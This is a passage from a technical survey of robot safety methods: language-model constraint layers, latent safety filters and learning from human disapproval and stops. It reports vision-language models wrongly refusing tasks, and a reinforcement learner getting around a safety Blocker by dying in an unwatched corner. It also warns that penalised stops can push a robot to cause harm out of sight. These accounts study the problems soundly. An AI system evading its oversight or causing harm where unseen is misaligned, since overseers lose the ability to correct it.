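For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers are "above", "caution" and "constrained rotation", and each changes the constraint layer in a different way.

"Above" becomes a region. The software copies the laptop's measured points, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach, and fits a smooth shape around both sets, which produces a column over the laptop. One shape of this kind, a box with rounded edges, has the formula

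g = (x/a)⁴ + (y/b)⁴ + (z/c)⁴,

where x, y and z give the gripper's position relative to the centre of the column and a, b and c are the column's half-widths. Since g equals 1 on the surface, h = g − 1 is positive outside the column and can serve as the control barrier function.

"Caution" lowers the speed at which the arm may approach the column. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues let h fall at a rate of up to h² normally and h²/4 with caution. If the column is 40 centimetres wide and the gripper is level with its centre and 10 centimetres from its side, the speed limit is about 24 centimetres per second normally and 6 with caution.

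"Constrained rotation" penalises turning the cup away from the orientation it had when the arm picked it up. It uses a penalty because a strict limit could leave the layer with no permitted command. The gripper's median turning speed was 75% lower with the cup than with a dry sponge, but the layer does not guarantee that the cup stays level.

In the main hardware test, a person steered a real arm through eight combinations of scene and held object, five times each, for 40 runs per method. The table covers five of these combinations and gives the share of time during which the arm broke at least one constraint.

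| Scene | Held object | No layer | Layer for collisions only | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

An ordinary collision layer is enough for the sponge but does little for the cup. People steering the arm to record demonstrations of moving a bottle completed 132 tasks an hour with the semantic layer and 120 without it.

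### When the language model leaves out a hazard

The 0% figures in the table cover only the constraints that GPT-4o generated. If GPT-4o had not named the laptop, the column of space above it would not have been off limits, the cup could have passed over the keyboard, and the table would still show 0%.

Brunke and colleagues tested GPT-4o separately on more than 50 constraints they had listed themselves. It found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it named were on their list. When it had to list all of a scene's constraints in one answer, these figures fell to 78% and 29%. The researchers revised their questions until the accuracy satisfied them, so 99% is probably optimistic for an unfamiliar kitchen. Each unnecessary constraint may also keep the arm out of space it could safely use.

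GPT-4o also received only labels, not images. If the software labels the laptop as a tray, even a perfect language model will not identify water as a hazard to it. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a vision-language model the camera image and the instruction. The model first decides whether to refuse the task, because some tasks, such as heating a metal cup in a microwave, are unsafe whatever path the robot takes. If it accepts, it calls a preset function such as "avoid above" and fills in the two objects, here the laptop and the cup of water. The software turns the laptop's points into a pillar and checks the corners and sides of a box around the cup, so that the cup's rim, as well as the gripper, stays out of the pillar.

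The researchers compared these function calls with an ordinary written prompt on seven models, including the four below.

| Model | Hazards missed, prompt | Hazards missed, functions | Tasks wrongly refused, prompt | Tasks wrongly refused, functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 7.5% | 79.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 23.6% | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3% | 10.8% | 0% | 1.6% |
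| GPT-6 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |

The functions helped GPT-4o, which Sosa Guzmán and colleagues chose for their robot partly because it was cheap. But four of the seven models, including the three newer ones in the table, missed more hazards with the functions than with the prompt. Newer models are better at this task, but none found every hazard.

Another response is to check for missing safety rules before the arm moves. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep a library of written safety rules, from which a small network selects those that apply to the task and scene. A planner proposes a sequence of actions, and a second model, the inspector, examines the image, the rules and the plan. If it finds the plan unsafe, it corrects the set of rules and the planner tries again. After three failures, the robot asks a person for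 help. New rules are added to the library once they pass a further check. The inspector can catch a rule that the network failed to select, but like the planner, it is a vision-language model, so it may overlook the same unusual hazards.

Robots can also learn about risk from how people behave. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) combines a vision-language model's assessment of risk with what a network learns from videos of people handling objects. The combination matched people's own assessments better than either part did alone.

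### Learning what failure looks like

For the bag of sweets, naming the hazard is easy. The hard part is knowing which movements will cause a spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn this from recordings. Their "latent safety filter" has three learned parts:

- A world model compresses the camera images into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and predicts the next z for any action.
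- A classifier l(z) is positive if the image shows no failure and negative if a failure has already happened. People label the training images.
- A value V(z) tells whether the robot can still avoid failure.

The classifier alone would react too late, because it turns negative only when sweets are already on the table. The value looks ahead:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of V(next z) }.

As in Tayal and Nambi's training method, V is the lowest score that will occur if the robot behaves as safely as it can from now on. If V is negative, the robot will fail from that state whatever it does. Finding these states is called reachability analysis. Control engineers have mostly applied it to systems with a few state variables and known equations of motion.

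A vase that the arm has nudged shows the difference between l and V. The scores are invented for the example.

| Vase | l | Best possible next state | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 1 | Upright | 1 |
| Leaning slightly | 0.6 | Upright, if the arm backs off | 0.6 |
| Past its tipping point | 0.2 | On its side | −1 |
| On its side | −1 | On its side | −1 |

In the third row nothing has broken yet, so l is still positive, but V is already −1. The robot has to act while the vase is in the second row.

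A latent state can contain hundreds of numbers or more, so nobody can fill in such a table for every state. The researchers estimate V with reinforcement learning inside the world model, which also produces a safety policy that picks the action with the highest V. While the robot runs, the filter predicts the result of the next command. If V stays above a small threshold, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise the filter replaces the command with the safety policy's action, whereas the layers in the previous section change a command only as much as necessary.

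Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem whose right answer they could calculate. The filter, which received camera images and the car's heading, prevented a collision from 240 of the 250 starting positions where one was avoidable. A filter that received the car's exact position prevented a collision from 246.

In the second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over, a rule that cannot be expressed as a minimum distance. The policy had been trained with a penalty for toppling the red blocks, but without the filter it still knocked blocks over in 36% of 50 runs. With the filter, this fell to 20%, and the arm completed the lift safely in all the other runs. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the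 blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not detect the fall until step 28.

The researchers compared this with a filter that estimates the probability of a failure and rejects actions whose risk is above a chosen limit. With the limit at 10%, the blocks fell in 28% of runs. With the limit at 5%, they fell in 22%, but the arm failed to finish the task in another 70%.

### The bag of sweets

The hardware test used an open bag of Skittles. To train the world model, the team recorded 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 runs in which the arm picked up the bag without spilling, and 150 runs in which it spilled. They also deliberately trained a bad policy by imitating demonstrators who lifted the bag by the closed end, with the opening sealed on the inside so that nothing could fall out.

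With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, a reduction of 63.6%. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet, and the other lost 24% of the contents. A policy trained on good demonstrations spilled one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it. The reduction is large, but the exact percentage is uncertain because each method had only 15 runs.

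The filter also worked when a person steered the arm. It stopped the person from pulling the bag up sharply by its closed end and slowed sideways swings, but it did not intervene when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

The system still prevented spills when the team changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with plain and peanut M&M's, probably because the world model mispredicted how they would move, since those bags are stiffer and the sweets have different weights. Nakamura and colleagues say that their system has no formal guarantee, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value can all affect the result.

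### What the camera cannot show

A camera may not reveal whether a cup is full. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied this problem with an arm tilting an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. They let the arm spill rice 50 times and recorded the world model's predictions. With camera images alone, the model predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, it made this mistake only once.

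Lowering the threshold for intervention makes the filter safer but also more restrictive. After the researchers set the threshold from the recorded spills, the arm spilled rice in 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle, with or without the touch sensor. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60% of attempts, while the camera-only filter allowed 18% because it could not tell whether the bottle was full.

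In some cases, extra sensors are needed only during training. In a second task, the arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it overheated. A filter trained on colour images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. The team then trained a world model to predict infrared images as well, still using only colour images as input. The new filter lifted the pan every time, but often earlier than necessary, because it had learned that lifting the pan helps but still could not measure the temperature.

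A world model, which learns to predict what comes next, can also lose information that the camera recorded, because its compressed state may leave out a detail that matters for safety. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how many safe movements a filter must refuse as a result. They sort recorded movements into groups that look alike in the latent state. Suppose the records contain 1,000 safe movements, 300 of which fall into groups that also contain a spill. A filter that makes one decision per group and permits none of the recorded spills must refuse at least those 300. Mootz and colleagues call this share of the safe movements, here 30%, the overlap.

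In the navigation task, the overlap was lowest with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. A filter using this encoder also blocked the fewest safe actions of the three designs tested. The encoder can recover details that the world model has discarded, but not details that the camera can't capture, such as the contents of an opaque bottle.

### When the world model predicts wrongly

The strongest objection to latent safety filters is that V is only as good as the predictions behind it. A world model can "hallucinate" in situations unlike its training data, predicting something plausible but false. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a world model trained without any data of a car entering a certain forbidden area. When the model was used to predict what would happen if the car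 drove in, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the car drive into the area.

Their remedy, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar situations as failures. Several networks learn to predict the next latent state from the same data. Where data are plentiful they tend to agree, and where data are missing they tend to disagree. The method measures their disagreement u and replaces the classifier's score with

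min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive scaling factor. If u exceeds ε, the score is negative even if the classifier finds nothing wrong. The researchers set ε using recordings kept out of training, so that the filter rarely rejects familiar movements.

They tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that pulled the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting arrangements.

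| Method | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

UNISafe halved the unfiltered policy's failures but overrode the policy in about 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the ordinary latent filter. In a Jenga test on a real robot arm, researchers replayed 50 movements that had brought the tower down, and UNISafe prevented more collapses than the ordinary filter.

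Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery patch on which a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement hardly changed, and UNISafe let the car hit an obstacle. But in a more complicated task, in which an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, UNISafe classed so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

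Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's recent errors. At each step, their filter compares the latent state it predicted with the one it infers from the new camera image. It then uses the lowest V among all states within a certain distance of the next predicted state. Large recent errors increase that distance, so the filter intervenes earlier. In the vase task, the original filter switched to the safety policy only after the vase had passed its tipping point. The new filter switched early enough for the arm to back away and finish the task.

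In 480 further trials, a real arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, replaying recorded throws that had succeeded or failed. When the filters received delayed camera images, the best of the older methods rescued only half as many failed throws as the new one. The new method still responds to an error only after it shows up in the images, so it can't save a vase if the first sign of a wrong prediction is that the vase breaks.

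### Telling the filter what to avoid

A latent safety filter normally covers one kind of failure and must be retrained for each new constraint. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids the retraining by training the filter on many possible constraints, each given as an image. The user can then show the robot a picture of the situation to avoid.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, from August 2026, uses written constraints such as "avoid the milk box". One network estimates V from the camera images, the robot's joint readings and the written constraint. The researchers tested it in 50 simulated scenes per task. The unfiltered controller's scores on the stacking tasks are zero by design, because it reached for the nearest block, which was always the wrong one.

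| Task | Measure | No filter | Filter with camera images | Filter with exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| | Task success | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Wiping a table | Collisions | 84% | 72% | 48% |
| | Dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 9% |
| Stacking three blocks | Grasped in the right order | 0% | 80% | 82% |
| | Stack completed | 0% | 52% | 48% |
| Stacking four blocks | Grasped in the right order | 0% | 64% | 94% |
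| | Stack completed | 0% | 0% | 14% |

The filter is much better at following the sentence than the robot is at finishing its task. With camera images, collisions fell by 12 points, but the wiping robot lost nine-tenths of its cleaning ability. Exact positions did not close the gap either. As with the layers in the previous section, the controller may not be able to continue from where the arm ends up. In the stacking tasks, the arm also hit blocks it had already stacked, or the safety policy moved the arm out of the camera's view.

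The filter responded to the object named in the constraint rather than avoiding every object in its way. When the controller steered towards an object in the block-moving task, the arm touched it in 26% of trials if the constraint named it and in 74% if it did not. For objects that were not in the filter's training data, the rates were 52% and 60%, so naming the object made little difference.

These tests involved no spills. The researchers defined failure by the distance to an object because they found no vision-language model reliable enough to detect failures in images. They tried eleven models on 250 images of failures, such as objects that had moved, tilted or spilled, and 250 images without failures. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56.4% of the failures. A filter against spills still needs people to label images.

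### Effects that nobody named or labelled

Suppose the cup is wet underneath and leaves a ring on the wooden table. A semantic filter prevents this only if the language model identifies the risk and one of the preset relations can express it. Relations such as "above" and "around" cannot express the rule that a cup may stand on a coaster but not on bare wood. A latent safety filter prevents the ring only if somebody has labelled images of rings as failures, and getting those images requires letting the robot stain a table or simulating the stain. Nobody would collect 150 examples of a robot injuring a person, although spilling sweets on purpose that many times is only inconvenient.

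UNISafe can sometimes avoid an effect that nobody labelled, because it avoids whatever is unfamiliar. But a wet cup leaves a ring on a table almost every time. If the training recordings contain hundreds of rings and no label marks them as failures, the filter treats them as safe because they are familiar. It is therefore most likely to permit side effects that are common and unlabelled, even when the table's owner would object to a single ring.

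## Learning from disapproval, corrections and stops

If a robot puts a wet cup on a table and it leaves a ring, the table's owner can object by saying "no", pushing the robot's arm aside or pressing a stop button. The objection can reveal a side effect that no designer listed and nobody labelled in the training images. The robot then has to work out what the person objected to and how much task performance to give up to avoid repeating it.

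### Two meanings of negative feedback

Control engineers use "negative feedback" for a loop that shrinks a measured error, where "negative" means only that the correction opposes the error. Suppose the cup should stay level and a sensor measures a tilt of 8 degrees. The controller compares this with the target of zero and turns the wrist the other way. If each correction halves the error, the tilt falls to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1.

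Such a loop corrects only quantities that a sensor measures and for which someone has set a target. It can keep the cup within a degree of level while the arm knocks over the vase, because the vase is not part of the error calculation.

In teaching, negative feedback is a person's signal that an action was unwanted. From here on, the term has only this meaning. Such feedback needs no set value, and the person may notice an effect that no sensor measures. But people give it rarely, often late, and without saying exactly what they mean.

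### How a "no" becomes a penalty

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, convert people's reactions into a learned penalty in three steps:

1. The robot collects examples of actions that people accept or reject. An accepted action gets a penalty of zero and a rejected one a fixed penalty, such as 10.
2. A standard prediction method, here a random forest (an average over many decision trees), learns to predict the penalty from features of the situation.
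3. The robot adds the predicted penalties to its model of the task and computes a new policy.

What the robot learns from an objection depends on the features in step 2. Suppose the owner objects when the arm carries a full cup over the laptop. If the robot records that the cup was full and the laptop was underneath, it can apply the lesson wherever the laptop is later, but if it records only the gripper's coordinates, it learns to avoid one spot on the table.

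A different method, RLIF, needs only the moment when a person steps in. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF as giving the robot a negative reward when an intervention begins. The robot can therefore learn from the intervention even if the person steers it clumsily.

### The slack method

A learned penalty does not limit how much task performance may drop. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein let the designer set that limit, called the slack. Saisubramanian's *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* gives an example in which the best plan for the task scores 10, where lower is better, and the slack is 5. The robot considers every plan that scores 15 or less and picks the one with the lowest total penalty for side effects.

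Suppose the arm can choose among three paths:

| Path | Task cost | Side-effect penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Short detour | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Long detour | 18 | 0 | 18 |

With a slack of 5, the arm takes the short detour, and with a slack of 8, it takes the long one. An arm that adds cost and penalty takes the long detour even if its owner would never wait that long. The designer also doesn't have to convert stains into seconds, because the slack is in the same unit as the task cost.

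To enforce the limit, the method restricts the actions available in each state. Let δ be the slack and γ the discount factor. An action is allowed only if its expected result for the task is within

η = (1 − γ)δ

of the best action's. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 5, each step may lose at most 0.25. Over an endless task those losses add up, after discounting, to 0.25 / 0.05 = 5. The rule therefore respects the slack but is stricter than the example suggests. Taken literally, it forbids a single step that costs 1 extra, although the whole plan would then cost only about 11.

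An algorithm can also find the smallest slack that lets the robot avoid all side effects. It solves the task once normally and once with every harmful action disabled, then takes the difference between the two costs. For the three paths, that is 18 − 10 = 8. If the task can't be solved without harmful actions, the user has to choose the slack. The researchers proved that the calculation is correct if the harmful actions are correctly identified. A learned penalty may not identify them all, and the calculated slack can then be too small.

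In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) point out another drawback. The method will use all its slack for even a tiny reduction in side effects. An owner who accepts a delay of up to a minute may therefore wait the full minute to avoid one drop of water.

### Experiments and a user survey

The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks, each on five 15-by-15 grids. In one, a robot pushed a box across floors where some surfaces suffered mild damage (a penalty of 5) and others severe damage (10). In the other, a car splashed water if it drove through puddles fast, which was worse when pedestrians were nearby.

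Where the robot could avoid side effects, 500 randomly chosen questions were enough to reduce them greatly, provided that the person rejected every harmful action. The slack the algorithm calculated was usually within 15% of the task's cost, and penalties tended to be higher when the researchers allowed only part of it. For box-pushing tasks with unavoidable damage, they set the slack at 15%, and the robot still learned to do less harm.

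These tasks were much easier than learning from a camera. In the box-pushing task, the predictor's only inputs were whether the robot was pushing the box and which of three surfaces it was on. That makes six combinations, so 500 questions covered each many times. When the researchers removed the surface type from the robot's state, it became worse at avoiding damage, because the same action now received approval on one surface and disapproval on another, and the robot could not tell the surfaces apart.

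Saisubramanian reports a survey about robots' side effects, run on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. It drew 183 valid responses about a vacuum cleaner that sprays water on the wall and 183 about a self-driving car that brakes sharply or drives fast through potholes. Respondents would tolerate mild to moderate side effects but wanted as few as possible. To reduce them, they were generally willing to give feedback and accept somewhat worse performance, especially from the car, perhaps because human drivers also take longer routes to avoid bumpy roads. Tolerance varied from person to person, so the same slack may not suit every household.

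### What each kind of feedback reveals

People can object in many ways. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies feedback along nine dimensions. It describes a tension between feedback that lets people express what they mean and feedback that a machine can easily learn from. The table compares the main formats for feedback about side effects.

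| Format | What the person does | What the robot learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects a proposed action | Whether that action is acceptable | A single action is hard to judge out of context |
| Approval with severity | Also rates the harm | That a broken vase is worse than a drip | Each answer takes more thought |
| Correction | Watches and takes over when necessary | Which action was wrong, and one that is acceptable | Somebody has to watch all the time |
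| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | Which of the two is safer | If both are harmful, one still counts as acceptable |
| Demonstration | Performs the task | Where its own plan differs from the person's | Nothing about situations the person never entered |
| Gaze | Looks at the scene | Which outcomes match where the person looked | People also look at what worries them |

In simulations by Saisubramanian and her colleagues, corrections needed the fewest examples. Lenient approval, in which the person rejected only severe harm, left the mild side effects in place. Strict approval, in which the person rejected everything harmful, worked well until side effects became unavoidable. The robot then could not choose the mild ones, because it had no way to tell them from severe ones. More demonstrations did not always improve learning, because they contained few examples of unacceptable actions.

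Gaze takes the least effort but is the hardest to interpret. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) treats an action as acceptable if its outcome lies where the person was looking. That makes sense for someone playing a video game, who looks where they intend to go. But someone who sees a vase about to fall will look at the vase, and the rule could count hitting it as acceptable.

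### Choosing what to ask and how

Since no format is best everywhere, Anand and Saisubramanian let the robot choose both the situations to ask about and the format. The robot starts by assuming that every action is safe and repeats these steps until it has used up its budget for questions:

1. It groups situations with similar features, such as "vase on carpet" and "vase on hard floor".
2. It asks more questions about groups in which recent feedback contradicted its earlier predictions.
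3. It chooses the format f with the highest score and asks the person.
4. If the person responds, it retrains its predictor and updates the scores.

The score in step 3 is

ψ(f) / (V(f) · C(f)) + √( log t / (n(f) + ε) ).

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will respond in format f, and C(f) is the effort it takes. The square root favours formats that the robot has rarely received. In it, t is the number of the current round, n(f) is the number of responses in format f, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

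V(f) is easy to misread. Anand and Saisubramanian call it information gain, which suggests that more is better, but the formula divides by it. V(f) compares the feedback with the predictor's output after retraining, averaged over the situations in question:

V = average of Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ),

where p describes the harm according to people's feedback, q the harm that the retrained predictor expects, and the sum runs over the actions a. It is the mismatch left after learning. A small V means that the predictor now reproduces the feedback.

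Suppose a person answers approval questions 90% of the time at an effort of 1, and the answers leave a mismatch of 0.5. The first part of the score is then 0.9 / (1 × 0.5) = 1.8. If the person gives corrections 60% of the time at an effort of 3, and the corrections leave a mismatch of 0.1, the result is 0.6 / (3 × 0.1) = 2. The robot therefore asks for corrections, although they take three times the effort. But the mismatch is also small when feedback contains nothing new. If a person approves ten actions that the robot already considered safe, V is close to zero and approval gets a very high score.

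In four simulated tasks, the method caused about as few side effects as the best alternative, or fewer. Avoiding side effects made the robot slower in three of the tasks. The table gives the average cost of completing each task.

| Task | Ignoring side effects | Adaptive querying | Perfect knowledge of side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a city without damaging the grass | 36.1 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
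| Reaching a goal past vases | 36.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| Pushing a box past hazards | 39.8 | 46.2 | 44.6 |

Task cost rose by 75% in the vase task, from 36 to 63, although the paper describes the effect on task performance as not substantial. Side effects were unavoidable in that task, so even a robot with perfect knowledge had a higher task cost when it reduced them. The learning robot's cost was higher still, presumably because it also avoided some harmless actions. The 36% rise in the navigation task is less certain, with a standard error of almost 14. In both tasks the robot added task cost and penalty with equal weights. A slack of 15% would have capped the cost in the vase task at about 41, but with more damage.

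In the fourth task, a video game in which a chicken crosses a road, learning to avoid cars made the robot much faster, because every collision pushed the chicken back.

A computer program generated the feedback in the first three tasks, and the method assumes that all feedback is immediate and accurate. The situations were also simple. In the vase task, the relevant features had three possible combinations, and the researchers set the method to form three groups.

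### Blocking actions during training

Objecting after a robot has broken a vase does not prevent the damage. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) studied an early method for stopping harmful actions before they happen. A person watches every action that the learning system proposes and replaces any that would be catastrophic, and the system receives a penalty for having proposed it. Meanwhile, a neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions and eventually takes over. The Blocker sits where a constraint layer would, but it learns its limits from a person instead of calculating them from distances.

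The researchers tried this on three Atari games, with about four and a half hours of human supervision for each. They defined certain events as catastrophes, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

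Penalising catastrophic actions without blocking them did not work as well, even when the penalty exceeded any reward the system could gain. In Pong, the system learned to avoid the forbidden zone, stopped encountering it, and then gradually forgot that entering it was penalised. Its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 30%. A robot that has learned from disapproval may therefore need a person or an automated system to keep signalling disapproval.

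An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had a more worrying failure, because the system learned to get around it. Dying at the right moment let the system replay the first level, where it could score more points. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the system learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker did not recognise the danger in that unusual position. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of 20,000 training frames, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20, so a few wrong labels had evidently been enough to let the system exploit the Blocker.

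Supervision time was the main obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong this gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. At that stage the system still attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted one in about every 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. So as a robot's behaviour improves, a person has to watch it for longer to teach it about its remaining mistakes.

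### Interventions on real robots

VLA models make supervision more practical because they start with considerable skill, so an operator can let the robot work and take over only when something goes wrong. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence this way to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso.

After each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded. The reward subtracts 1 for every time step and a large amount for failure. A second network estimates how far the robot is from success. During training, an action is marked positive if it helped by more than a set threshold and negative otherwise, except that an operator's corrections are always marked positive. The VLA model trains on all the actions with their marks, and in use it is prompted only for positive ones.

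On the hardest tasks, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

Some of the prevented failures were side effects, but only because the team had defined spilling the coffee as a failure. If the arm had broken a vase beside the machine and still served the espresso in time, the movements that broke the vase might have counted as positive. Even if an operator stepped in, the method would mark the correction as good without necessarily marking the preceding movement as bad.

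Corrections also vary in quality. Amin and colleagues note that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts do it inconsistently. These problems are worse with humanoids because an operator has to steer a whole body and two hands. *ROVE* (2026) warns that a humanoid trained to imitate such interventions can pick up hesitant or even wrong movements. Its method instead learns which parts of the interventions helped.

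Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, looked at which parts of a correction are consistent. When operators corrected an arm that was plugging in a phone charger, their corrections varied about three times as much at one joint as at another. BEE trains a network to predict, for each joint, the average correction and its spread σ. It then limits how far the new command a may stray from the predicted corrected command â:

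average over all parts of the command of (a − â)² / σ² ≤ ε.

Here ε is a fixed limit. When people always make the same correction, σ is small and the robot has to stay close to that correction, but reinforcement learning has more freedom when corrections vary. An adjustable weight enforces the limit, as in Lagrangian training.

The researchers compared BEE with RLT, a method that trains the policy on the corrections directly. Each method started with about 20 recorded episodes of corrections and then practised for up to 70 more. The table gives success rates over 60 trials per task, followed by the share of practice time steps in which a person had control.

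| Task | Before practice | RLT | BEE | Human control, RLT | Human control, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 100% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.3% | 65.3% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 26.2% | 27.4% |

BEE learned a great deal from little practice. RLT also reached 96.7% on the charger, with about three times as much data. But aligning the cloth still required a person to control the robot for almost two thirds of the practice time, and none of these scores measures what else the arm touched.

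An operator may notice unwanted contact that the scores do not reflect. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026) mentions that an earlier version of its method made a real robot touch the table unintentionally while placing beads. This was one reason the researchers used a different version for their main tests on real robots.

*UniIntervene++* uses a learned agent to supervise the robot. The agent decides when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, with a person as backup. This saves labour, but like the Blocker, the agent may fail to intervene in situations unlike those it learned from.

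### Asking people or letting them interrupt

In adaptive querying, the robot decides when to ask for feedback. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it should. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted objects in a workshop while a humanoid robot brought them crates. They could press thumbs up or thumbs down to rate whether the robot kept enough distance. For 21 of them, the rating prompt appeared after every third crate the robot took away. The other 23 opened it whenever they wanted.

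People who received prompts gave about nine answers each, compared with five for those who chose when to answer, and did not report a heavier mental load. But 93% of the prompted answers were positive, compared with 78% of the volunteered ones. Volunteered answers were also a much better match for how safe people later said they had felt. Apparently, someone startled by the robot may have calmed down by the time the prompt appears.

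The experiment's design may partly explain the difference. The prompt appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have put people in a generous mood. The robot also stopped before every collision, so its distance was in a sense always sufficient. The experiment measured the quality of the answers but did not train a robot on them.

Volunteered feedback has gaps too. The researchers excluded four of the original 48 participants for giving no feedback. A robot that treats silence as approval would have counted these four as having no complaints. A sensible design would let people object at any time and have the robot ask questions to fill the gaps.

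There is little other evidence on this. Coroiu and colleagues also reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 on robots that learn from human feedback and found 20 studies that measured effects on both the robot and the people. Only one measured how safe people felt, and most of the 20 had fewer than 25 participants.

### Late and mistaken signals

The overseer in the Pong experiment took an average of 0.8 seconds to judge each observation. An arm that receives 50 commands a second, like those of Amin and colleagues, would carry out 40 more in that time. If the robot penalises its latest command, it therefore penalises the wrong one. It could spread the penalty over the last second or so, but harmless movements would then receive part of it, and the robot would need more examples to distinguish them from the movement the person disapproved of.

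Even prompt feedback can mislead when harm is rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 actions are harmful and that a person judges 98% of actions correctly. They will reject about 10 harmful actions and about 20 harmless ones, so two thirds of the rejections are mistakes. If the robot learns from all of them, it will avoid harmless actions needlessly. If it discounts rejections that it cannot explain, it may ignore a correct one. Asking again about rejected actions helps if the mistakes were slips, but not if the person misunderstands what the robot is doing.

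### Effects the person does not notice

People can object only to what they notice. The slack method covers side effects that appear immediately after an action, such as a splash, but not delayed ones, such as water that seeps into a laptop and ruins it an hour later. It also needs to assign a penalty to each action separately, so it misses cumulative damage, such as a rug that wears out after a thousand crossings when a single crossing does no harm.

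Penalising interventions can also create the wrong incentive. A robot that loses points whenever somebody presses stop can avoid the penalty by causing less harm or by causing it where nobody is looking. The second can happen without any intent to deceive, because training will favour a path behind the sofa if the arm's collisions there go unpunished. Training similarly favoured the corner of the screen where the Blocker did not react. Cameras and later inspections of the room can let the operator penalise some of the harm that nobody saw. The operator should also count damage separately from the number of stops.

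### Which action the person meant

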